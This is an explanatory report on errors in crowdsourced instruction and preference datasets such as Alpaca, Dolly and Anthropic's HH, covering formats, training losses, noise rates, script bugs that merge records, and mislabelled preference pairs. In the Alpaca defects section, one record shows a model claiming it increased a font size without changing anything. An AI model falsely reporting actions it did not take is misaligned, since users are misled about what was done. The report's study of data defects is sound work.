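# Quality control of crowdsourced instruction and preference data

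## What are instruction and preference datasets, and how do they train a model?

Developers use the examples in instruction and preference datasets to turn a language model into an assistant. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so afterwards it continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *RLHF Book*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, to which such a model may respond with more questions about capitals. Further training changes this behavior. Instruction data pair requests with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better.

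Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, wrote or rated much of the data in instruction and preference datasets. Volunteers, company employees and, increasingly, other language models supplied the rest. The examples contain errors, such as answers that miss the question, two answers run together in one field, and labels that mark the worse answer as the better one. Quality control means preventing, finding and repairing these errors. The harm an error does depends on how training uses the record that contains it.

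### The records

Dolly 15k, an instruction dataset from the software company Databricks, has four text fields per record, which TensorFlow lists in its dataset catalogue as category, instruction, context and response. An invented record in that layout looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| category | closed QA (a question to answer from a supplied text) |
| instruction | In what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? |
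| context | Work on the bridge began in 1923, and it opened to traffic in March 1932. |
| response | It opened in 1932. |

The instruction and context together form the prompt, and the response is the text the model learns to produce. The context is empty when a task needs no reference text. The category only helps people sort the records.

A preference record, or preference pair, has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The documentation page PyTorch's *Preference Datasets* gives a toy example:

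| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| prompt | What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers? |
| chosen | Fix the hole. |
| rejected | Take them off. |

Real pairs are less tidy. PyTorch reproduces one from the Helpful and Harmless (HH) data of the AI company Anthropic, which opens with a user helping a grandmother with her mobile phone. The chosen response offers help and invites details, while the rejected one recommends "self-management behaviors" for the grandmother. HH also lacks a separate prompt field. Anthropic explains that each line holds just two texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected", so software has to recover the prompt from the text they share. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a widely used training library, recommends storing the prompt explicitly.

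Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong.

### The chat template

A model receives each record as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short program called a chat template produces this sequence from the record's fields. For each message in order, the template in the RLHF Book writes a marker that opens the turn, the name of the role (system, user or assistant), a line break, the message and a marker that closes the turn. The trousers record with its chosen response becomes a single string: opening marker, "user", the question, closing marker, opening marker, "assistant", "Fix the hole.", closing marker. When the trained model is in use, the template stops after "assistant", and the model generates the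 text that follows until it produces a closing marker.

Model families use different markers, so the same record yields different strings for different models. The template in the RLHF Book checks that user and assistant turns alternate, but it only trims whitespace from the ends of each message and copies the rest unchanged. A stray "Human:" or a second answer inside the response field therefore enters the string as part of the answer.

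### The loss for imitation

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce the example answers. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, has the same form as in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each example has a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the answer tokens before it. The model $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to token $y_t$. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The tokens with the lowest probabilities add the most, and they may come from a fact the model hasn't learned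 or from a sentence unrelated to the prompt.

The loss covers only the answer because training software masks the prompt, so the model does not learn to write users' questions. In a conversation with several turns, some developers count only the last reply towards the loss. Others count every assistant reply, which also trains the model to imitate any weak replies before the last one.

A pretrained model learns to imitate example responses quickly. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise that trains a small model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

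### The losses for preferences

A preference pair contains no score, only a choice, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected response and $r(x,y)$ a score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is then

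$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they can't compare answers to different prompts.

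A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is a language model with an extra layer that outputs such a score. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The penalty has weight $\beta$.

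Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that penalised problem: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

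$Z(x)$ is very costly to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference between two scores. What remains is a score that comes from the language model itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting $s_\theta$ into the Bradley-Terry model yields a loss of the same form as the reward model's, but on the parameters $\theta$ of the language model:

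$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs in which the model currently ranks the rejected response higher.

All three losses treat the recorded data as correct. The SFT loss has no term for the possibility that $y$ is a bad answer, and neither preference loss has one for a swapped label. The Bradley-Terry model does allow for some disagreement, since it predicts that raters will pick the lower-scored answer about 12 times in 100 when the scores differ by 2. But when they differ by 6, the predicted share falls to about a quarter of one percent, so a mistaken click on an obvious pair counts as very strong evidence about the answers. When the model already ranks a pair correctly,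 a reversed label also gets more weight in training than a correct one. If the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, the correct label pulls on the gap with a weight of 0.12, while the reversed label pulls in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much.

A bad chosen response can also enter training twice. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, so the same text is used first as an example answer and then as the preferred response in a pair.

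### Six datasets that recur

Databricks employees wrote the prompts and answers in Dolly 15k, about 15,000 pairs in all. The company told them not to use generative AI and allowed no web source except Wikipedia. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company invited all 5,000 employees to contribute. The dataset has no preference labels.

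For OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, volunteers wrote prompts and assistant replies and ranked competing replies to the same message, so the data can be used for both imitation and preference training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) place OpenAssistant and HH in the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets and criticise the limited quality controls of both.

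In HH, crowd workers wrote the prompts and language models wrote both answers. The workers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn, which produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the harmlessness task, they tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, so a harmless assistant should avoid the reply they picked.

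NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset also combines machine answers with human judgement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and that models wrote all but 5.9% of the answers. At least three human raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained its reward model to predict these five scores directly, using a squared-error loss, so here too the model is trained to match the recorded scores even when they are wrong.

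This report includes Alpaca and UltraFeedback because their defects are well documented, although machines produced the parts of both datasets that matter most here. Alpaca is a Stanford instruction dataset of 52,000 records (Willison 2023, *Hello Dolly*). An OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family generated its requests and answers, starting from a small set of human-written tasks.

UltraFeedback takes its prompts from existing collections and its answers from a range of language models. GPT-4 rated the answers. Lambert describes the usual way to turn such ratings into preference pairs, in which the highest-rated answer becomes the chosen response and the rejected response is drawn at random from the lower-rated ones. An error in a single rating can therefore change which answer a model learns to prefer.

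### Noise rate

The noise rate of a preference dataset is the share of its pairs that are mislabelled by a stated reference standard. If $r^*$ is the score that the standard assigns and the dataset has $N$ pairs, then

$$\text{noise rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r^*(x_i, y_{w,i}) < r^*(x_i, y_{l,i})\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each pair whose rejected response scores higher and 0 otherwise. Coin-flip labels have a noise rate of 50%. Above that, the labels point the wrong way more often than the right way.

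A dataset's noise rate depends on the standard used to judge its labels. In a sample of about 320 HH comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected was unusually poor, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. Roughly 37% of the sample is therefore mislabelled if the researchers' judgement is the standard, but none of it is if the workers' own judgement is. It is not obvious which standard to use, because Bai and colleagues deliberately let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

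Published noise rates also depend on the standard used to judge the labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise rate of commonly used preference pairs at 20 to 40%. The range comes from studies of different tasks with different standards, including 19 to 37% for crowd workers on a set of test questions called MT-Bench and 21 to 27% for reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. For their own experiments, Gao and colleagues needed a standard that could judge any answer, so they trained a large reward model on the existing human preference pairs and treated its scores as correct. This let them control the noise rate exactly, but it also made any consistent error in the human labels part of the standard.

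### What is open in 2026

Little recent human preference data is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human datasets released for models. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models, and three to five raters judged each comparison independently. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA publishes the comparisons that ended in ties but leaves them out of reward-model training. HelpSteer2-Preference adds another 9,125 comparisons. HH and OpenAssistant remain available under permissive licences, though their answers date from 2022 and 2023.

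Cost and contracts partly explain the shortage. Lambert puts the price of a small order from a data vendor at about $500,000, and vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Many teams use ratings from language models instead.

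## What goes wrong in the responses, and how does it get there?

Some responses in instruction and preference data are bad because a person or a model wrote them badly. Others were good answers until software joined two together, cut one short, or put part of one in the wrong field. The finished record rarely shows which happened, so someone has to read the code that built the dataset or look for traces in the text, such as a leftover item number.

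### The DONKII taxonomy

In *DONKII* (2023), Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues examined three instruction datasets and sorted the errors they found into six categories. One dataset, Alpaca, was machine-written. For the other two, Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and Super-Natural Instructions, researchers and volunteers wrote templates that turned each item in existing datasets, such as those for question answering or sentiment analysis, into a request with an answer. One template applied to one dataset is a "task", so a mistake in a template can spoil every record in the task.

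The last column of the table counts the faulty records in a sample built from Alpaca, 146 in all. The examples also come from Alpaca, except the one for formatting.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | An answer that is missing, ungrammatical, in the wrong form or beside the point; a reversed yes/no label | A request for the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008 gets the factor of "2, 4, and 8" (the result, 2, happens to be right) | 13 |
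| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False statements, facts that go out of date, wrong arithmetic | "The average of 10, 12, and 15 is 12.67." (It is 12.33.) | 14 |
| Noise | Stray technical text, or a copy of the instruction in the answer | The input field of an essay request contains "No input required." | 77 |
| Underspecified input | A request without the material or detail needed to carry it out | The input for a tweet about an article is just "The article", and the answer announces the rescue of 63 bears | 13 |
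| Model-modality mismatch | A request that needs an image, a table or a web page | "How would you use this photo in a marketing campaign?", with a placeholder for the photo | 29 |
| Formatting | Missing spaces or corrupted punctuation | "I decide togotothe tidepool" (Super-Natural Instructions) | 0 |

In the taxonomy, off-topic responses belong under incorrect output, which has a subcategory for answers that relate to the instruction but don't follow it, such as code for computing an average when the user wanted the average itself. Concatenated responses and template leakage have no main category of their own and fit best under noise.

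Two of the categories depend on what the assistant should be able to do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat an underspecified request as an error because a good assistant would ask for the missing article instead of inventing one. They also assume a text-only model without tools. A request about a photo or a web page may be reasonable for a model that can see images or open links, but an answer is still made up if its writer never saw the photo or page.

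The researchers searched each dataset differently, and for Super-Natural Instructions they used the project's revision history. They compared the first uploaded version of each of 1,613 tasks with the version after peer review and found 455 tasks in which at least one answer had changed. Two of the researchers and a master's student then judged the changes. In 17 tasks, all three agreed that at least 90% of the changed records had contained an error.

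The researchers took 300 Alpaca records that were missing from a version cleaned by volunteers and paired each with the most similar record in the cleaned version. Three of them judged, without knowing which version each record came from, whether one was clearly better because the other contained an error. For P3, they read the worst-scoring records from the 20 tasks whose answers a language model assigned the lowest probability. They found empty answers, answers with severe spelling or factual mistakes, and prompts that had lost essential context. They then repaired these tasks and planted artificial errors in P3 to create a benchmark with known numbers of errors for automatic error detection.

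The annotators settled their judgements in a round-table discussion, not by majority vote. Although all of them were experts, they sometimes missed crucial details on a first reading and changed their minds when others pointed out what they had missed. The discussion made the labelling more careful, but it also prevented the team from reliably calculating annotator agreement.

Their guidelines told annotators to be lenient and call the two records equal when they were unsure whether something was an error or when their preference felt subjective. One rule told annotators to judge only the output, because nobody knew whether a clumsy input with a good answer harms training. Another rule nevertheless counted a stray "NoInput" in the input field as an error. Noise makes up more than half of the faulty Alpaca records in the table, but because of this second rule, some of those records may have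 had good answers. A stray "NoInput" is part of the prompt, which SFT masks from the loss.

None of these figures is an error rate for a whole dataset. The Alpaca sample contains only records that volunteers had already changed or removed, and at least half of the 300 comparisons ended without an agreed error in the Alpaca record. The 17 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions had to meet a strict criterion to be included. Their 585 faulty records include 64 formatting errors. These seem to come from a single task, because 64 was also the most records that the researchers took from any one task. All but five of the other faulty records had incorrect outputs.

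### Defects that volunteers found in Alpaca

Gene Ruebsamen and other open-source contributors produced the cleaned version in a project called AlpacaDataCleaned. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists ten kinds of defect in the original. Many involve requests that the generating model could not carry out. One record asks for a 200-word summary of a BBC article but supplies only a link, and the answer is a fluent account of protests in Belarus. Another asks for a headline for an article at the placeholder address news.example.com, and the answer is a headline about NASA's Mars 2020 mission. In a third, the input is `<Picture Attached>` and the answer is "Triangle".

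The list also includes wrong answers. One record gives the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 as 5 instead of 4.5, and another converts 25 metres to 25 kilometres. The volunteers estimate that about 80% of the answers to Alpaca's math problems are wrong. They give no sample size or method, so the figure is best read as the impression of people who had worked through many of the records.

Other answers are empty, or consist of "N/A" or `<No Output>`. In response to a request to increase the font size to 12 points, the model says the font size has increased, although it changed nothing. The volunteers also found requests about code that didn't include the code, stray control characters, and four different spellings of the marker for an empty input.

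The card's example of a merged record starts with the question "Should I invest in stocks?" The answer gives sensible, cautious advice, then continues with two hash signs, the label "18. Instruction:", a request to identify the noun in a sentence about an apple, and the answer "Apple". According to the card, the original dataset contained many such merged instructions "for some reason".

The name "cleaned Alpaca" can refer to the dataset before or after April 8, 2023, when, according to the project's page, *Cleaned Alpaca Dataset*, volunteers replaced about 50,000 uncurated records with data from GPT-4. Comparing the original Alpaca with the later cleaned version therefore measures the effect of changing the generating model as well as that of repairing errors.

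### Corrections to Dolly

People wrote the answers in Dolly 15k, and their mistakes look different. *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, by He, Garg and Mueller of Cleanlab, discusses records that received low scores from the company's error-finding software. One writer named Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. Another, given a text with the birth years of four people surnamed Liebers, picked Mario, born in 1960, as the eldest, although Matthias was born in 1958. Other answers contain typing errors, such as "Irag" for Iraq and, in a list of mammals and reptiles, "snack" for snake. Cleanlab files the record with the list under spelling, but the answer also places cockroaches and caterpillars among the reptiles.

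Some of Cleanlab's corrections are open to dispute. The software flagged an answer that credits Alberto Santos-Dumont with inventing the airplane, a view with wide support in Brazil. It also flagged "January 10" as the date the world celebrates Hindi Diwas, and the suggested correction is September 14. India celebrates Hindi Diwas in September, but World Hindi Day falls on January 10, so the employee may have been right. Cleanlab sells the software and chose the examples to demonstrate it. The article does not estimate how many Dolly records are wrong.

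The annotation-software company Argilla had annotators correct the dataset by hand. *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* describes Argilla's workflow, which assigns each record to one annotator, who either writes a final version of the instruction, context and response or discards the record. The annotators changed the response more often than any other field. According to Argilla's *Dataset Card for databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, they corrected about 400 records, less than 3% of the dataset.

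However, an edit doesn't always mean the response was wrong. The Argilla guidelines asked for responses that were as complete and concise as possible, so annotators also changed correct answers that were wordy. Since each record went to only one person, there is no way to tell whether a second annotator would have made the same change.

### How a script merges two records

The script that generated the dataset is in the Stanford Alpaca repository and offers a good explanation for the merged records. To save money, the Stanford team had the model write many records in each call. The prompt contained three human-written tasks, numbered 1 to 3 and separated by lines of three hash signs, followed by "4. Instruction:" for the model to continue. Generation stopped at number 20, so a full call yielded at most 16 new records, numbers 4 to 19, rather than the 20 mentioned in the documentation. The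 script also blocked the token that the model would normally use to end a text, so that it would keep going.

A second part of the script then cut the long text into records. Suppose that the model has reached number 7 and, in this invented case, writes two hash signs instead of three after its answer:

```
7. Instruction: Name the capital of Norway.
7. Input:
<noinput>
7. Output:
Oslo
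##
8. Instruction: Give the plural of the word "leaf".
8. Input:
<noinput>
8. Output:
Leaves
###
9. Instruction: Translate "good night" into Spanish.
9. Input:
<noinput>
9. Output:
Buenas noches
```

The script cuts only at three hash signs, so records 7 and 8 stay together in one piece. It expects this piece to be number 7 and searches it for "7. Instruction:", "7. Input:" and "7. Output:". It finds each label exactly once, and the piece passes the check. The labels that begin with 8 don't match the search, so the script treats them as ordinary text. Everything after "7. Output:" becomes the answer:

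| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| instruction | Name the capital of Norway. |
| input | (empty) |
| output | Oslo ## 8. Instruction: Give the plural of the word "leaf". 8. Input: `<noinput>` 8. Output: Leaves |

The result is both a concatenated response and a case of template leakage. The script also discards records that the model wrote correctly. It looks for labels that begin with 8 in the next piece, finds 9 instead, and rejects the piece. The numbering stays off by one for the rest of the call, so the script rejects all the later records too.

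The published stocks record has this form, with two hash signs followed by a label for item 18. The code and this example suggest that the model produced the second record because it generated many records in one call, and that the splitter failed to remove it because it recognised only one separator. The Stanford team did not publish an explanation. The code in the repository may also differ slightly from the script that produced the released data, since it removes inputs that consist of `<noinput>`, yet the volunteers reported finding that marker. The number of merged records in Alpaca is unknown.

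### A stop string inside an answer

The same script can empty or shorten a correct answer. It set the model's interface to stop at "20." or at a new line starting with "20", because either normally meant that item 20 had started. But answers also begin on a new line, so if the correct answer is "20 square centimetres", generation stops before the first character and the interface returns a record with an empty output.

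The script discards the last record of a call if the text was cut off at the length limit. It has no such rule for text that ended at a stop string, and it never checks whether the output is empty, so the empty record would enter the dataset. The example of an empty answer in the *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* is a request for the area of a rectangle of 4 by 5 centimetres, to which the answer is 20. This closely matches the failure described here, though the link is again an inference. An answer that ended with "in 2020." would lose its last three characters and end with "in 20".

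Stop strings can't account for every empty answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found one after a request for a flow chart of how a web browser works, which a text model may have failed to draw. The script was supposed to remove such requests with a list of forbidden words. "Flowchart" is on the list, but this request spells it as two words. The filter also checks only the instruction, so a link or a picture placeholder in the input field gets through. The script blanks an input only if it is exactly `<noinput>`, so "No input" and "noinput" survived.

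### Mistyped speaker labels

Messages in human-written data can merge in much the same way. No Robots stores conversations as separate messages, each with a role, but in *Merged content in messages*, the Hugging Face user thomlake reported 15 records in which user and assistant text had run together. In the one record shown in full, a chatbot recommends *Murder on the Orient Express*, and the same message continues with "User;" and the user's reply that they have already read it.

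The writer probably typed the whole conversation into one text box and wrote "User;" instead of "User:", so a program that looked for the colon missed the change of speaker. The roles after that point are also wrong. The chatbot's next recommendation is labeled as the user's, and the user's answer, "Nope, I've read that one too.", is labeled as the assistant's. A model trained on every assistant message would learn to produce that answer.

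thomlake found the records by checking the order of the roles. This one ends with two assistant messages in a row, which is impossible in a normal exchange. The chat template in the RLHF Book would reject it for the same reason. If a merged message leaves the roles alternating correctly, however, the check doesn't notice it. Fifteen is therefore a lower limit for this kind of error in No Robots, and it amounts to about 0.15% of the dataset.

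### Models that write past the end of their turn

Generation normally ends when the model produces an end marker. If the software is set to stop at a different marker from the one the model learned, generation continues, and the model writes the user's next question and then answers it. A dataset builder who saves the raw output gets a single response containing several turns, including their speaker labels.

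Mismatched markers do occur. Vicuna, a chatbot that the research group LMSYS released in March 2023, first used three hash signs as the separator between turns. This was risky because three hash signs also mark headings in Markdown, a common format for chatbot answers. In version 1.1, LMSYS switched to a dedicated end token, which made it easier to tell when to stop. The new version soon needed a fix too, nmuendler's *Fix special tokens (otherwise model will not stop appropriately)* (2023).

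Such a model has plausibly contaminated training data, because many instruction datasets consist of answers saved from other models. But a badly split transcript could leave the same text behind. A leaked "Human:" at the end of an answer is not enough to tell which happened, unless the builder kept the model's raw output.

### Chat logs and conversions

HH stores each conversation as one long text, with "Human:" or "Assistant:" before every turn. These labels are part of the format, but they become a defect if they aren't removed when the text is converted into separate messages. In at least one converted copy on Hugging Face, messages with the role "user" still begin with "Human:". A chat template then adds its own role marker, so the speaker is marked twice in the model's input. In this case the leaked label is in the prompt, but if a converter misses a label in the middle of the text,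 the label and the turn after it can end up in a response.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) audited HH's content by hand and with automated methods. They focused on the quality of the human feedback and whether it makes models safer, so their audit contains little information about conversion errors of this kind.

ShareGPT conversations come from web pages, and text from the page can end up in the answers. A cleaning script for the data removes the button label "Copy code", character counts, and counters such as "2 / 3" at the start of an answer. It also drops the first message when a log begins with ChatGPT's turn. These rules are good evidence that the problems occurred in the raw data, but they don't show how often.

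A log that begins with ChatGPT's message instead of the user's can reverse the roles. According to *ShareGPT implementation*, a discussion on the forum of the model-serving software vLLM, a vLLM benchmark took the first two turns of each conversation as the request and the answer, regardless of who wrote them. When ChatGPT's message came first, it became the request and the user's message became the answer. The benchmark only measures speed, so no model learned from these pairs, but a training script that did the same would teach a model to write like the user.

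To train *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, LMSYS split the long ones into segments that fit the model's 2,048-token limit. A public adaptation of the splitting code keeps each user message with its reply, so it doesn't cut answers in half. But a segment can still begin with "Now make it shorter" when the text to be shortened is in the previous segment. The reply, which was good in the original conversation, then seems to be about something nobody mentioned.

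### Truncation at a length limit

In P3, preprocessing cut off prompts that were too long, and in question-answering tasks this could remove the passage that contained the answer. The recorded answer was still correct, but nobody could have derived it from what remained of the prompt. Weber-Genzel and colleagues fixed this by removing the records that exceeded the length limit.

Truncation can also affect the answer. When a model reaches its output limit while generating data, the answer breaks off mid-sentence, and the fragment looks like any other record unless the builder checks why generation ended. Training software can cut off a complete answer if the prompt and answer together are too long. In both cases the closing marker is missing, so the model being trained gets no example of where the answer should end.

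This problem grows with the length of the answers. The Stanford Alpaca team trained on at most 512 tokens per example, but answers in the Alpaca sample that Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined average 44 words, so the limit can't have affected many records. ShareGPT conversations are much longer, so LMSYS raised the limit to 2,048 tokens.

### Where off-topic responses come from

Text in the wrong field can make a good answer look off-topic, as can a lost prompt or a badly cut conversation. One Dolly instruction asks the reader to categorise "these superheroes" as Marvel or DC Comics but doesn't name any. The response is an unsorted list, "Thor, Flash, Iron Man, Super Man, Wonder Woman, Captain America". He and colleagues suspect that part of the instruction ended up in the response field by accident, which fits the record well because the instruction lacks such a list. Similarly, a second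 record has a question about time zones and only a list of states as the answer. If the suspicion is right, the employee's real answer is missing, and moving the list back would fix only the instruction.

A script can also attach answers to the wrong prompts, for example when one of two parallel lists loses an entry and every later entry shifts by one place. Weber-Genzel and colleagues simulated this kind of error in five P3 tasks by giving records the answers to other records. They took the method from earlier research on error detection and had not found such mismatches in P3. Shifted answers are possible in the datasets described here, but no case has been documented.

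Other responses are off-topic when they are first written, which can happen when the request doesn't make clear what kind of answer is expected. The Stanford team noticed that their model tended to add "write a program" to instructions, which left it unclear whether the answer should be code or the result of running it. They removed instructions that began with those words, but this filter could miss requests that only implied a program.

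In HH, an off-topic machine-written answer became the chosen response only if a person selected it. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, found many pairs in which the chosen response describes the subject of the question without answering it. In one, the user asks how to make a piñata, and the chosen response explains what a piñata is, while the rejected one gives instructions.

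Off-topic replies can also stay in a conversation after someone has noticed them. The crowd-worker instructions *TRAIN AN AI ASSISTANT TO BE HELPFUL AND HONEST* advise workers to tell the model in their next message if it goes off-topic or makes a mistake. This keeps the conversation natural, but the bad reply remains in the log, and developers who train on every assistant turn will train on it despite the complaint that follows.

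## How do preference labels and scores come out wrong?

Even when both answers in a preference pair are complete, the label can mark the worse one as better and train a model to prefer it. Raters sometimes make mistakes, and sometimes they have no good answer to pick. Software can also corrupt a sound judgement before it is stored in the dataset.

### Unreliable labels in HH

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-read part of HH, a dataset of crowd workers' choices between machine-written answers, and traced its unreliable labels to six sources. They then looked more closely at pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs in which annotators agreed that both answers were bad. The last two columns of the table give each source's share of these two groups.

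| Source | Example from HH | Annotators disagreed | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's mistake | A user wants more ideas for a date, and the chosen response offers to invent a board game | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, too little context | A visitor to San Diego is offered Legoland and the zoo, or shopping and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A user wants software that reads books aloud, and gets a follow-up question or an immediate suggestion | 29% | 25% |
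| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people in a new city | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both | Two answers that help with a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Two answers that miss the point of a joke about numbers | 4% | 36% |

In the board-games example, the model has already suggested several activities for couples, including Scrabble and poker. The user likes the idea of board games and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen response, the model claims to be an expert on board games and offers to create a customised one. In the rejected response, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues quote the question as a request for "other activities", but in the full transcript the user may have wanted other board games. Since the chosen response doesn't name any other board games,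 the label is hard to defend on either reading.

Raters may disagree because they have different criteria, such as speed or precision, or because they see the same faults but differ on how much those faults matter. For example, one preference pair answers a question about meeting people. The chosen response disclaims any expertise and offers to find a suitable service, while the rejected one describes research on student friendships and on how people find jobs. A strict rater would call both useless, while a lenient one might slightly prefer the chosen response.

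The percentages make the boundaries between the six sources look firmer than they are. Yeh and colleagues present the book-reading example as a matter of criteria, because a follow-up question could lead to a better recommendation. But the user had just said that most of the books were in epub, and the chosen response asks which format the user is interested in, so another reader could reasonably classify the example under mistakes.

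Plain mistakes make up only 2% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, but this does not estimate how much of HH is mislabelled. When a crowd worker has picked an obviously worse answer, later annotators tend to agree that the other answer is better, so the pair is not in the low-agreement group. That group consists mostly of hard cases, and whether a label can be wrong in such cases depends on what one takes disagreement to mean.

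### A forced choice between two bad answers

HH's crowd workers had no way to record that both answers were bad. A worker who saw two replies that helped plan a burglary still had to prefer one. According to Yeh and colleagues, workers in such cases chose at random or based on an unimportant detail. The dataset records these choices in the same form as clear preferences.

Training treats the two kinds of record alike. If workers settle ties at random, the effects of those labels partly cancel out over many pairs, but if they tend to settle them by length or tone, the model learns the same preference.

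Such labels also make noise rates hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 300 of them, both answers are equally bad and the workers choose at random. The other 700 have a clear winner, which the workers miss 70 times. Against a reference standard that allows ties, 70 pairs are mislabelled, a noise rate of 7%. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so using one as the standard also counts about half of the random choices as errors, and the noise rate for the same labels rises to about 22%.

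Some prompts contribute to wrong labels because they give the model little chance to produce one answer that is clearly better than another. Some HH workers, for example, sent only a greeting or asked the model to guess their eye color.

### The harmlessness labels

In the harmlessness part of HH, workers marked the more harmful reply, so the chosen response is the one they didn't mark. It doesn't have to be good, and a reply that consists of punctuation can be chosen just because it is harmless.

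Chehbouni and colleagues measured how often this happened. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen harmless conversations. They accepted the workers' ideas of what counts as harmful and judged only whether the model went along with the request.

In 11.8% of these conversations, the chosen response was acceptable because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In another 44.5%, the chosen response was harmless only because the model repeated the question, misunderstood it or produced nonsense, such as `<one of the words from the list>`. In the remaining 43.7%, a harmful response was chosen because the alternative was worse.

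Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". A model trained on the pair receives the less harmful answer as the preferred one, with no indication that both were unacceptable. But the 43.7% isn't a noise rate, because if the rejected response was worse, the label is correct by the workers' standard, even when the chosen response contains instructions for a crime.

Some of the workers' prompts were very unlikely to produce a harmful reply. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. When both answers are innocent, comparing them for harmfulness gives no clear winner.

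### Wrong answers that raters chose

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, checked whether the chosen responses in HH are correct. They used GPT-4o to find the conversations about mathematics, drew 50 at random, and asked three annotators to mark each example whose chosen response contained a wrong answer. They found wrong answers in more than 40% of the sample.

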